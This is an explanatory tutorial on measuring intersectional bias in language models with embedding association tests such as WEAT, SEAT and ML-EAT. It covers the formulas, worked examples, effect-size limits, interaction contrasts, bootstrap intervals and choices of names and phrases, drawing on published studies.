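# Measuring intersectional bias in language models with embedding association tests

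## How an embedding association test works

An embedding association test measures stereotypes in a language model by comparing how close the model's representations of words are to one another. The model represents each word or sentence as an *embedding*, which is a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts in the training text end up with similar embeddings. The test measures whether the embeddings of words that stand for a social group, such as women's first names, are closer to those of words for one trait ("salary", "office") or another ("wedding", "parents"). *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the original version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Early tests mostly examined race, gender or age one at a time. Later researchers applied the same calculation to *composite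 identities*, which are groups that combine two or more social dimensions, such as elderly rural women.

### Words as vectors

A list of numbers also describes an arrow in space, and in that role it goes by the name of a vector. With two numbers the arrow lies on a sheet of paper. Word embeddings often have around 300, which nobody can picture, but the geometry works the same way. The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

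cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart and have a cosine of about 0.71.

The 2017 results come from GloVe, a method that builds each word's vector from counts of the words that occur near it. Caliskan and colleagues used a ready-made set of GloVe vectors trained on a web crawl of 840 billion tokens (roughly, words). The set has a vector of 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million distinct tokens. Nobody labelled any word as pleasant or feminine, so any associations in the vectors come from which words appear near each other. Compressing the raw counts into 300 numbers per token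 strengthens these associations, and in pilot work the raw counts gave much weaker results.

GloVe and its contemporary Word2Vec produce *static embeddings*, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. The name Will therefore shares its vector with every other use of that spelling. Later models such as BERT and the GPT series produce *contextual embeddings*. Guo and Caliskan (2020) explain in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* that such a model computes a word's vector from the sentence around it, so the same word gets a different vector in each new sentence. Static vectors have another limit, which Caliskan and colleagues point out in the 2016 preprint of their paper. The GloVe set has no vectors for phrases of several words. This matters a good deal for composite groups, because the set has vectors for "women" and "elderly" but none for "elderly rural women".

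### From reaction times to cosines

WEAT copies the design of a psychology experiment that Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) introduce with a thought experiment in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*. A person says "hello" to every male face and "goodbye" to every female face, and follows the same rule for male and female names. This is easy even when faces and names are mixed. If the rule is reversed for names only, each task alone is still easy, but the mixture becomes slow and error-prone because people already connect male names with male faces.

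Their Implicit Association Test (IAT) turns that slowdown into a measurement, in five steps:

1. A person at a keyboard sorts words from two *target* categories, say flowers and insects, with a left key and a right key.
2. The person sorts words from two *attribute* categories, pleasant and unpleasant, with the same keys.
3. Both kinds of word now alternate, so that flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share one with unpleasant words.
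4. Flowers and insects swap sides.
5. The mixed task returns with the new pairing, so that insects share a key with pleasant words.

The IAT effect is the difference in average response time between the two mixed tasks. In the first experiment, 32 students did both tasks for flowers and insects and again for musical instruments and weapons. The awkward pairing slowed them by an average of 129 milliseconds if it came first and 223 milliseconds if it came second. A later experiment in the same paper found a preference for White over Black names among White students who described themselves as unprejudiced.

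Caliskan and colleagues kept the four sets of words and replaced reaction time with cosine similarity. If a person would be quick to pair "rose" with "happy", the vectors for those two words should have a high cosine similarity.

Psychologists use "implicit" in two senses. It can describe a measure that gets at an attitude indirectly, without asking the person to report it, or a mental process that runs automatically or unconsciously. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) recommends the first sense, because researchers can readily agree on whether a measure is direct but have much more trouble agreeing on how automatic a mental operation is. Only the first sense applies to embeddings, since a table of vectors has no reaction time and presumably no mind. An "implicit bias" in a model is an association that a researcher computes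 from vectors without asking the model for an opinion. The term implies nothing about unconscious attitudes, and psychologists still dispute their role in the human test.

### The formulas, with an example

The test needs four sets of words. X and Y are the target sets, equal in size, which stand for the two groups under comparison. A and B are the attribute sets, which stand for two opposed traits. For a single target word w, the *association score* is its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B:

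s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive score means that w lies nearer to A. The test statistic adds up the scores in each target set and takes the difference:

s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

The number that papers usually report is the *effect size*, d:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y together

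Researchers normally arrange the sets so that a positive d agrees with the stereotype. Finally, a permutation test gives a p-value. It pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) in every possible way, and finds the share of splits that beat the real one:

p = Pr[s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > s(X, Y, A, B)]

The text of the 2017 paper describes shuffling the attribute words, but its formula shuffles the target words, and later papers follow the formula.

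The following example is small enough to work out by hand. It uses two flowers and two insects as the target sets, two pleasant and two unpleasant words as the attribute sets, and invented cosines.

| Target word | happy | peace | rotten | ugly | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose (X) | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.28 − 0.12 = 0.16 |
| tulip (X) | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
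| moth (Y) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 − 0.11 = 0.02 |
| wasp (Y) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 − 0.17 = −0.10 |

The flower scores sum to 0.26 and the insect scores to −0.08, so the test statistic is 0.34. The flower scores average 0.13 and the insect scores −0.04, a gap of 0.17. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.097. Dividing 0.17 by 0.097 gives d = 1.75.

To compute the p-value, the test considers all six ways to split the four words into a first pair and a second pair. Their test statistics are 0.34, 0.18, 0.06, −0.06, −0.18 and −0.34. No split has a larger statistic than the real one, so the formula as written gives p = 0. If ties also count, as the paper's text describes, the real split matches itself and p is 1/6. With four words, p can't be lower than that, so the d of 1.75 here can't be statistically significant. With eight words per set, there are 12,870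 splits and small p-values become possible. Even then, the p-value measures only how unusual this grouping is among all regroupings of the same words.

The effect size d measures how far apart the two sets' scores are relative to the spread of all the scores. It doesn't indicate which side of zero either set falls on, or how large the gap is in cosine terms. In the example, adding 0.20 to all four association scores would put every word, including "wasp", nearer to the pleasant words, but d would still be 1.75. It would also stay at 1.75 if all four scores were divided by 100, even though the differences between them would almost vanish.

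### Why the effect size stops at 2

The psychologist Jacob Cohen's benchmarks, under which an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, don't directly apply to a WEAT effect of 1.75 because they assume a different denominator. When Greenwald and colleagues compared Korean American with Japanese American students, they divided the gap between the groups by the pooled standard deviation *within* the groups. WEAT divides by the standard deviation over both sets together, which grows with the gap.

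For two sets of equal size the relation is exact. Call the gap between the set means D. Each set's mean then lies D/2 from the overall mean, and the variance over all the words splits into two parts:

overall variance = variance within the sets + D²/4

So d = D / √(variance within the sets + D²/4). The less the words within each set differ, the larger d becomes. If they do not differ at all, the denominator is D/2 and d is 2. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) proves that d always lies between −2 and 2.

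The same relation converts a conventional effect size into WEAT's. If δ is the gap divided by the within-set deviation, then

d = δ / √(1 + δ²/4)

A conventional effect size of 0.8 becomes 0.8/√1.16, or about 0.74, while 0.5 becomes 0.49 and 0.2 hardly changes. The adjustment grows with the size of the effect. The 1.75 in the flower example corresponds to a conventional effect size of about 3.6. Near the ceiling, a small difference between two WEAT scores can therefore reflect a large difference in how far apart the sets are.

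Two teams can get different scores from identical vectors if they use different versions of the standard deviation. The calculation above divides by the number of words, as Schröder and colleagues do. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) uses the same formula but with the sample standard deviation, which divides by one fewer. For the four invented words, this lowers the score from 1.75 to 1.51 and the maximum possible score from 2 to 1.73. The difference matters mainly for short lists, since with 16 target words the maximum is 1.94.

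A d of zero also does not show that a model is free of the association. Schröder and colleagues argue that WEAT can confirm that a stereotype is present but cannot prove that it is absent. They construct a case in which each target set holds one word that leans one way and one that does not. The set means are equal, so d is 0 even though individual words are biased. If every target word has exactly the same association score, the denominator is zero and d is undefined.

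### Control tests and the 2017 results

Greenwald and colleagues began with flowers and insects because nearly everyone prefers flowers and the preference raises no social concern, and Caliskan and colleagues began there for the same reason. A comparison with a known and harmless answer serves as a *control test*. Suppose a race test on a new model returns a d close to 0. If the flower-insect test also returns a d near 0, the method is not working on that model's vectors and the race result is worthless. If flowers come out clearly more pleasant, the low race score is more credible. Passing the control test still doesn't guarantee that the race test works, because a model may represent ordinary nouns such as "rose" and "wasp" well but rare first names badly.

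On GloVe the control worked, and so did every other comparison that Caliskan and colleagues tried. The main results, beside the human ones they set out to reproduce:

| Target sets (X vs Y) | Attribute sets (A vs B) | IAT, people (d) | WEAT, GloVe (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers vs insects | pleasant vs unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Instruments vs weapons | pleasant vs unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
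| European American vs African American names | pleasant vs unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male vs female names | career vs family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Math vs arts words | male vs female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science vs arts words | male vs female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental vs physical disease | temporary vs permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young vs old people's names | pleasant vs unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

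The human and GloVe scores are on different scales. The human scores use a standard deviation across people, and the GloVe scores use one across words, so a GloVe score of 1.81 and a human score of 0.72 do not mean that web text is more than twice as sexist as the people who took the IAT. Caliskan and colleagues also warn against this comparison. The table does show that the GloVe vectors, which were trained only on text, match the direction of the human results in all eight tests. In the preprint, Word2Vec vectors trained on news articles also gave large, significant effects in every test.

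Caliskan and colleagues also ran the test on names from a well-known hiring experiment, in which economists sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the candidate's name. Candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. The names gave a d of 1.50 with the pleasant and unpleasant words of the original IAT, and 1.28 with a shorter list published later. The names and their vectors were the same in both tests, so the difference of 0.22 came entirely from the choice of attribute words.

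A later paper, *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024), reanalysed the tests in the table and reported the average cosines behind the effect sizes. Young people's names had an average cosine of 0.20 with pleasant words and 0.11 with unpleasant ones, compared with 0.07 and 0.02 for old people's names. Both groups of names are closer to the pleasant words, and the d of 1.21 reflects only that the gap is larger for young people's names. In the math and arts test, math words were closer to male terms by 0.01 (0.10 against 0.09) and arts words were closer to female terms by 0.01 (0.24 against 0.23), yet d was still above 1.

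In the race test, European American names had an average cosine similarity of 0.12 with pleasant words and 0.09 with unpleasant ones, while African American names averaged about zero with both. Wolfe and colleagues suspect that African American names were scarce in the training text, and Caliskan and colleagues had already dropped some of them for being too rare. The cosines support the claim that European American names lean towards "pleasant" more than African American names do. They do not support the stronger claim that the model ties African American names to unpleasantness, although a d of 1.41 could be read that way. Each target set was significantly nearer to its own attribute only in the two control tests, flowers against insects and instruments against weapons, and not in any of the social tests.

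### Why two single tests can miss a group

None of these comparisons singles out Black women. *Intersectionality*, a term that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced in 1989, is the idea that race, gender and other dimensions combine, so that one cannot work out how people treat Black women from how they treat Black people in general and women in general. The same is true of association scores. Suppose that the names of white women and Black men both have a mean association of 0.10 with pleasant words, and that those of white men and Black women both have 0.02. With equal numbers of names in each group, white names and Black names both average 0.06, as do men's names and women's names, so a race test and a gender test both return zero. Yet Black women's names are much less associated with pleasant words than those of white women or Black men.

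Real word lists worsen the problem because a list for "women" always represents some women more than others. The female names in the 2017 career test were Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann and Donna. The resulting score applies to the women whom web text mentions by those names, and it doesn't separate Black women from white women. Some stereotypes also apply to a combination of groups but to neither group alone. Guo and Caliskan give the example of "hair weaves", which are stereotypically linked with African American women but not with African Americans or with women. For reasons like these, Tan and Celis (2019) wrote new tests specifically for African American women in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*.

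### The family of tests

Several later tests use WEAT's formulas and differ mainly in their inputs. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which May and colleagues introduced in 2019, places each word in a bland sentence such as "This is a doctor" and uses one vector for the whole sentence. The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), from Guo and Caliskan, takes the word's own contextual vector from many naturally occurring sentences and pools the resulting effect sizes. In *Invisible Influences*, Arimanda, Mukund and colleagues (2026) call the word-level and sentence-level tests I-WEAT and I-SEAT when the target sets are composite identities. The "I" stands for "intersectional."

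| Test | What gets a vector | Kind of vector | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT | a word on its own | static | usually one dimension |
| SEAT | a whole template sentence | sentence vector from a contextual model | one dimension or several |
| CEAT | a word inside a sampled sentence | contextual | one dimension or several |
| I-WEAT | a word | static if it follows WEAT strictly | composite |
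| I-SEAT | a whole sentence | sentence vector, as in SEAT | composite |

In practice, authors use these names loosely. Arimanda and colleagues take both their word-level and sentence-level vectors from RoBERTa, a contextual model, and they describe CEAT as a comparison of sentence embeddings, whereas Guo and Caliskan compare words. To compare an I-WEAT score from one paper with a WEAT score from another, a reader has to check which model produced the vectors and what text it was given.

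## Choosing which groups to compare

A report of "bias against Black women" in a language model can mean three different things. The names of Black women may be further from pleasant words than those of white men, the most privileged group in a comparison of race and gender. They may be further from pleasant words than the model's separate associations with race and gender would predict. Or the model may link Black women with a different kind of stereotype from those about Black men or white women. A study can show any one of these without showing the others, and each requires its own comparison.

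| Claim about Black women | Groups to score | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Worse off than the most privileged group | white men, Black women | a lower mean association with pleasant words than white men have |
| Worse off than the parts predict | all four race-by-gender groups | a mean below the sum of the race and gender effects |
| Different in kind | all four groups, with words for a specific stereotype | an association that neither Black men nor white women share |

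### Whether biases add up

*Implicit bias, intersectionality, compositionality* (Chamberlain, Holroyd and colleagues, 2023) criticises three models that psychologists use for bias against people in several stigmatised groups. In the additive model, the total bias is the sum of the biases about each group. In the multiplicative model, the total is larger than the sum. In the category dominance model, the judgement depends almost entirely on one dimension, such as class.

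All three models assume that bias about a composite group differs from bias about its parts only in amount. Chamberlain and colleagues object that concepts often don't combine that way, since a combination can gain features that its parts lack and lose features that they have. People think of talking when they think of pet birds, but rarely when they think of pets or of birds. They associate migration with birds but not with pet birds. The "angry Black woman" stereotype is an example of a gained feature, since people don't usually stereotype white women or Black men as personally angry. In a study of likability, participants rated white gay men below white straight men but Black gay men above Black straight men.

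The likability result contradicts the additive model, and a single scale from likeable to unlikeable was enough to detect it. But such a scale can miss a difference in kind. Chamberlain and colleagues point out that stereotypes of poor Black men involve gangs and crime, while poor white men face the "white trash" stereotype. Both are negative, so the two groups could get the same pleasantness score. They recommend abandoning the three models and building measures around stereotypes that people report in interviews, though they don't reject numerical tests. For embeddings, their advice amounts to testing for an emergent trait, one tied to the composite group but to none of its component groups.

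Psychological research suggests that participants asked about women tend to think of white women, and those asked about Black people tend to think of Black men. *Unequal Representations* (2020) reports the same pattern in word embeddings, where the female category is implicitly white and the Black category implicitly masculine. A score for "women" is therefore not a neutral basis for predicting the score for Black women. A study can avoid this problem by scoring white women and Black men explicitly, with separate lists of names. The names will still hint at age and class, and the study can't separate those effects unless it crosses those dimensions too.

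### Tan and Celis's five tests

Tan and Celis used such a design in 2019. They took names for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared five of the six possible pairs of groups on the pleasant and unpleasant words from the 2017 race test. A positive score means the first group's names are closer to the pleasant words. The scores below are for GloVe's static word vectors.

| Test | First group | Second group | Effect size (d) |
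|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | white women | Black women | 1.19 |
| I2 | Black men | Black women | −0.63 |
| I3 | white men | Black men | 1.06 |
| I4 | white men | white women | −0.22 |
| I5 | white men | Black women | 0.48 |

Tests I3, I4 and I5 each compare white men with another group, so they show how far each group is from the most privileged one. Tests I1, I2 and I5 all involve Black women. Tan and Celis ran the five tests on seven models, with up to three kinds of vector each, and concluded that Black women face larger effects than either Black men or white women. Wherever the I5 effect was significant at the 0.01 level, it was larger than the I3 and I4 effects, except with contextual word vectors from the smaller version of BERT, where the effect was 0.42 for Black women and 0.85 for Black men.

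The conclusion depends heavily on counting only significant results. Across all 20 reported combinations of model and vector type, I5 exceeds both other scores in only 10, and in one of those all three scores are negative. GloVe is one of the exceptions, because Black women's names are closer to white men's (0.48) than Black men's names are (1.06).

The choice of pleasant and unpleasant words probably explains part of this. An ordinary test of men's against women's names on GloVe, using the same attribute words, gave −1.31, meaning that women's names were more closely associated with the pleasant words. I2 and I4 are also negative, so women score as more pleasant than men within each race. On this scale, being a woman partly offsets the penalty for being Black. Chamberlain and colleagues raise the same problem about tests on people, where the positive words have included "beautiful" and "lovely".

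Other traits might give a different ranking. When Tan and Celis tested GloVe, men's names were more associated with competence than women's (a score of 1.62), and white names more than Black names (1.49). Both differences disadvantage Black women, but the five crossed tests cover only pleasantness. This also limits their finding that race matters more than gender. I3 was significant in nine cases and I4 in only two, but both tests measured pleasantness, on which one wouldn't expect women to do badly.

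The lists of names also come from different sources. Three come from a study of online advertising, while the white men's names come from the older tests that Caliskan and colleagues reproduced. Any difference between the sources, such as how common the names are, could be mistaken for a difference between white men and the other groups.

### Why effect sizes don't add up

The five GloVe scores compare white men with Black women both directly and through an intermediate group. Going from white men to white women and then to Black women gives scores of −0.22 and 1.19, which sum to 0.97. Going through Black men instead gives 1.06 and −0.63, which sum to 0.43. The direct test gives 0.48.

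Raw mean differences could not disagree like this if every test used the same names. Write m for a group's mean association score. Then

[m(white men) − m(white women)] + [m(white women) − m(Black women)] = m(white men) − m(Black women)

The white women's mean cancels out, as the Black men's mean does on the other route. Effect sizes do not necessarily add up in this way, because each test divides by its own standard deviation. I4 uses the standard deviation across white names of both genders, and I1 uses the one across women's names of both races.

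In this case the denominators can't explain the whole discrepancy. If each test compares two lists of equal size, the first route can match the direct test only if white men's association scores have more than three times the variance of Black women's. But if the variance is that much larger, the route through Black men always gives a larger gap than the direct test, however spread out the other two groups' scores are. The five published scores therefore can't all come from the same four equal-sized lists, so some of the lists, or their sizes, must have changed from test to test.

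A study can avoid both problems by fixing the four lists in advance and reporting raw means. If it needs a standardised figure, it can divide every gap by the same standard deviation, computed over all four groups, and both routes will still give the same result.

Effect sizes are misleading when the word lists are very short. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) points out that with one word per target set, d is always at its limit of 2 or −2, because nothing varies within either set. A researcher who represents each composite group by a single phrase, such as "Black women" and "white men", will therefore get an effect size of maximum magnitude from almost any model.

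Schröder and colleagues prove that the association score is not "magnitude-comparable", meaning that its scale can differ between attribute sets. A gap of 0.05 between raw means on pleasantness may therefore not be equivalent to the same gap on competence. Switching to d doesn't solve this, because d depends on the spread within each group, a problem that *The SAME score* (2022) also warns about. Raw means are safest for comparing groups within one model and one pair of attribute sets, as in the next calculation.

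### The additive prediction and the interaction contrast

To test whether Black women are worse off than the parts predict, one first needs the prediction. Suppose the mean association scores with pleasant words are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Black | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The *additive prediction* starts from white men and adds the two single differences. Among white people, being a woman adds 0.01. Among men, being Black subtracts 0.04. So the prediction for Black women is

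0.05 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.02

The *interaction contrast* is the measured mean minus the prediction:

0.00 − 0.02 = −0.02

Black women's names score 0.05 below white men's. Simple addition accounts for 0.03 of that, and the other 0.02 is the interaction.

The contrast shows that the gender difference changes with race. White women score 0.01 above white men, while Black women score 0.01 below Black men. The contrast does not show that something unusual happens to Black women in particular, because white men also score 0.02 lower than the other three groups would predict (0.06 + 0.01 − 0.00 = 0.07, against a measured mean of 0.05). Saying that Black women bear the extra penalty is an interpretation that depends on treating white men as the starting point.

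Papers also scale the contrast differently. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) measures each group against the overall average instead of against a privileged group. In the example, the overall mean is 0.03, the mean for Black people is 0.005 and the mean for women is 0.03. The paper's formula gives 0.00 − 0.005 − 0.03 + 0.03 = −0.005, a quarter of the earlier figure. The two versions always differ by a factor of four in a balanced two-by-two design, so readers need to know which one a paper uses.

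Many studies skip the additive prediction and test only whether a composite group does worse than each of its parts. Rahul and colleagues show that this criterion doesn't detect interactions. If the white women's mean were changed to 0.04, being a woman would lower the score by 0.01, and the additive prediction for Black women would be 0.00, exactly their measured mean. The interaction would be zero, yet Black women would still score below both white women and Black men. Tan and Celis's comparison of I5 with I3 and I4 uses the same criterion, so it can support the claim that Black women are furthest from white men, but it can't show that their disadvantage exceeds the sum of the separate effects of race and gender. Tan and Celis describe their work on how identities interact as preliminary.

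The mistake has a large effect in practice. Rahul and colleagues generated 150 synthetic datasets with no interactions, using three chat models' answers about invented Indian personas. Each dataset had 738 combinations of two identities, such as a religion and an age group. The usual criterion, with its standard significance test, falsely flagged an average of 66 combinations per dataset. On the real answers of 13 open models, it flagged 52 per model, while a test against the additive prediction flagged 22. Only about nine combinations appeared on both lists, so the usual criterion also misses most of the real interactions. It tends to miss them when two identities shift a score in opposite directions, as gender and race do in the GloVe pleasantness tests.

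Even a genuine interaction need not reflect a special stereotype, because a group's score might depend on only one of its identities. If race alone determined Black women's score in the first example, their mean would be the same as Black men's, 0.01. The contrast would then be 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, because Black women would lack the small advantage that white women have.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, compared survey answers simulated by eight models with real answers from 15 waves of a large US opinion panel. Among real people, the shift in opinion for a two-identity group was close to the sum of the shifts for each identity. In 75–82% of cases, a single identity explained the errors in the models' answers better than the sum did, and the models tended to drop race and religion. Vectors may behave differently from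 written answers, but these findings are a reason to check whether a composite group's score just copies the score of one of its parts before calling an interaction a stereotype.

### Putting an interval on the contrast

A contrast of −0.02 means little without some idea of how much it would change with other names. The simplest way to find out is to resample the names, a procedure that statisticians call the bootstrap:

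1. Compute the association score of every name in the four groups.
2. From each group, draw as many names as it contains, at random and with replacement, so that some names appear twice and others not at all.
3. Compute the four means and the interaction contrast from the drawn names.
4. Repeat the draw several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the contrasts.

If each group has eight names and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.04, the standard error of one group's mean is 0.04/√8, or about 0.014. The contrast combines four means, so its standard error is twice that, about 0.028. For an estimate of −0.02, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.075 to 0.035, which includes both zero and penalties much larger than the estimate. Reducing the margin of error to 0.02 would take about 62 names per group. Interactions are estimated less precisely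 than simple gaps because they combine four uncertain means instead of two.

This interval is still too narrow, because it treats the attribute words as fixed. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object that tests like WEAT average each word's cosines and then treat the averages as raw data, which discards the variation among the individual cosines. In simulations, they obtained similar results from data they had generated without bias.

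A partial remedy is to resample the attribute words as well, using the same draw for all four groups in each round. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak prefer a hierarchical Bayesian model, which jointly estimates the variation among individual words and among groups. They also add lists of neutral words as a baseline. Their intervals were fairly wide, and the differences between stereotyped and neutral words were not very large. Neither method accounts for names missing from the list.

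### Splitting one score into its parts

An interaction contrast summarises four groups in one number, so it hides even more than d does. ML-EAT, the multilevel test from Wolfe and colleagues, makes the components visible. Level 1 is the ordinary WEAT effect size. Level 2 takes each target group T on its own and asks whether it leans towards attribute set A or B. For each attribute word x, let u(T, x) be its average cosine with all the words in T. Then

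d(T, A, B) = [mean of u(T, a) over A − mean of u(T, b) over B] / standard deviation of u(T, x) over all words in A and B

A permutation test shuffles the attribute words to give a p-value. Level 3 omits the standardisation and reports the mean and standard deviation of the cosines for each pair of target group and attribute set.

At Level 2, each group can lean significantly towards A, towards B or towards neither, so two groups give nine possible patterns. The career and family test has a Level 1 score of 1.81 on GloVe, which could reflect men's names leaning towards careers, women's names leaning towards family, or both. At Level 2, women's names lean strongly towards family (−1.39), but men's names don't lean significantly either way (0.31). The Level 3 cosines show the same pattern, with men's names averaging 0.18 with career words and 0.16 with family words, and women's names averaging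 0.09 and 0.23.

Wolfe and colleagues also found that Level 1 can change sign while the pattern stays the same. They tested CLIP, a model that embeds images and text together, on pictures of white and Black people. With bare attribute words, d was 1.05 in favour of white people. When they put the words into the phrase "a picture that brings to mind", d was −1.20. In both versions, pictures of both groups were more strongly associated with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones, and only the relative strength changed.

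For a race-by-gender study, Level 3 gives eight average cosines, two for each group. These help interpret the contrast of −0.02 in the earlier example. Black women's mean association of 0.00 might come from cosines of 0.15 with both pleasant and unpleasant words, or from cosines of zero with both. The second case would suggest that the names are too rare in the training text, as with the African American names in GloVe. One can also compute the contrast separately for each attribute set. The overall contrast would be the same whether Black women's names were 0.02 less similar to pleasant words than addition predicts or 0.02 more similar to unpleasant ones. Level 2 scores don't work for this calculation because each has its own denominator.

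### How quickly the comparisons multiply

Two races and two genders give four groups and six pairs. With four races, two genders, three age bands, four regions and three classes, the number of groups is

4 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 288

and the number of pairs is 288 × 287 / 2 = 41,328. If a model had no biases at all, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about 2,070 significant results on average. A paper that tested all the pairs and reported the 20 most striking would have no trouble filling a table.

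The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each pair here would need a p-value below about 0.0000012. With eight names per group, the WEAT permutation test has only 12,870 possible splits, so its p-value can't go below about 0.00008. Each group would need at least 12 names for any result to count as significant, however biased the model was.

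A better approach is to ask fewer questions. Measuring disadvantage relative to one privileged group takes 287 comparisons instead of 41,328. To study interactions, researchers can fit one additive model to all the names, with an effect for each race, gender, age band, region and class. They can then check how far combinations of two identities, such as old and rural, depart from the model's predictions. The five dimensions have 101 such combinations. This also pools the data, since names from all the old rural groups contribute to the same estimate. However, averaging across groups could hide a stereotype specific to, say, old rural women.

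Rahul and colleagues use a correction that fits this design and accounts for the overlap between tests. They keep each persona's additive prediction but randomly flip the sign of the residual, which removes any interaction while preserving the single-identity effects. They then refit the model, record the largest standardised departure among all the combinations, and repeat this 2,000 times. A combination in the real data counts as an interaction only if its departure exceeds 95% of those maxima. On synthetic data without interactions, the method found a false interaction in 8.7% of datasets with summary scores and 4.7% with individual answers, against a target of 5%. The rate rose to 20% when the answers were rounded to whole numbers, but association scores are continuous and don't have that problem.

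These corrections do not increase the number of available words. Testing 288 groups with twelve names each would require 3,456 names, and it is hard to think of even one first name that reliably signals race, gender, age, region and class at once.

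## Choosing words that stand for a composite group

A study can represent a composite group with first names typical of the group, such as Latoya for Black women or Alejandra for Latina women, or with phrases that state the identity, such as "elderly rural woman". Names are common in ordinary text but signal only a few dimensions of identity. Phrases can express any combination, but people seldom write them. The choice also affects the scores. Earlier research had found stronger gender bias with names than with group words such as "woman", but *Investigating Gender Bias in Turkish Language Models* (2024) found the reverse.

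### What first names signal

A name like Latoya signals both race and gender, but it also suggests age, because American parents mostly chose it in the 1970s and 1980s. Other names suggest class or religion. Some names are also ordinary words. Ebony is a dark wood, Jasmine is a flower, and the Indian name Anand means "joy", which could affect a pleasantness test in Hindi.

Names are also imperfect signals of race and gender. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, selected US names for which at least 65% of bearers belonged to one racial or ethnic group and at least 65% to one gender. If exactly 65% of a name's bearers were Black, exactly 65% were women, and race and gender were independent among them, only 42% would be Black women (0.65 × 0.65). Most names are more strongly gendered than that, but a name can never indicate the combination more reliably than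 it indicates race or gender alone.

Strict thresholds leave few usable names. Nayeem and Rafiei had race and gender data for 414,493 first names from Florida's voter rolls. Only 7,469 of them, under 2%, had at least 100 bearers and a 70% majority for both race and gender. The smallest of the eight race-by-gender groups, Asian men, had 286 names. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) found no name in their data whose bearers were mostly American Indian or Alaska Native.

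Names usually can't represent a group defined by three or four dimensions. Parents choose a name at birth, so it may reflect their own region or class, but it can't reflect a disability acquired at 40 or a later move to the countryside. An and Rudinger left out ability and sexual orientation because they are hard to infer from a name.

### What phrases signal

Phrases get around the shortage of single words for composite groups, but they create other problems. Writers tend to mention an identity when it is unusual or relevant to the topic. "Disabled rural women" might appear in a policy report, whereas hardly anyone writes "non-disabled urban men". A comparison of the two can therefore reflect the fact that one phrase has a typical context and the other has almost none.

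The words in a phrase also have associations unrelated to people. "Old" describes shoes and bread as well as women, so a low pleasantness score for "old woman" may be poor evidence of how a model represents elderly women. Researchers can check this by attaching the same adjectives to objects. If the scores for "rural road" and "urban road" differ as much as those for "rural woman" and "urban woman", the difference probably reflects the adjectives more than a stereotype about women.

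### An example from India

Sahoo, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *IndiBias*, used both approaches to build composite groups for India. They crossed gender with religion, caste or age:

- For religion, they chose 14 first names each for Hindu men, Hindu women, Muslim men and Muslim women. These were the most frequent names in the training text of two models for Indian languages.
- For caste, they combined terms such as "dalit" or "brahmin" with gendered nouns, as in "dalit boy".
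- For age, they used phrases such as "young boy" and "old lady".

The dataset also covers regional stereotypes, but the composite tests omit region, and no group combines more than two dimensions. Sahoo and colleagues put the names and phrases into bland sentences such as "Anjali is here" and computed SEAT effect sizes for ten models in English and eight in Hindi.

The caste tests used the pleasant and unpleasant words from 2017. The scores below are for MuRIL, a model trained on Indian languages. A positive score means the first group is closer to the pleasant words.

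| First group | Second group | English (d) | Hindi (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper-caste men | lower-caste men | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| upper-caste women | lower-caste women | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| upper-caste men | upper-caste women | −0.26 | 0.53 |
| lower-caste men | lower-caste women | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| upper-caste men | lower-caste women | 0.03 | 1.11 |

In MuRIL, upper-caste terms score as more pleasant in both Hindi and English. Lower-caste women are the furthest from upper-caste men in Hindi, but in English the two groups are almost level and lower-caste men score worst. Which group appears worst off therefore depends on the language tested.

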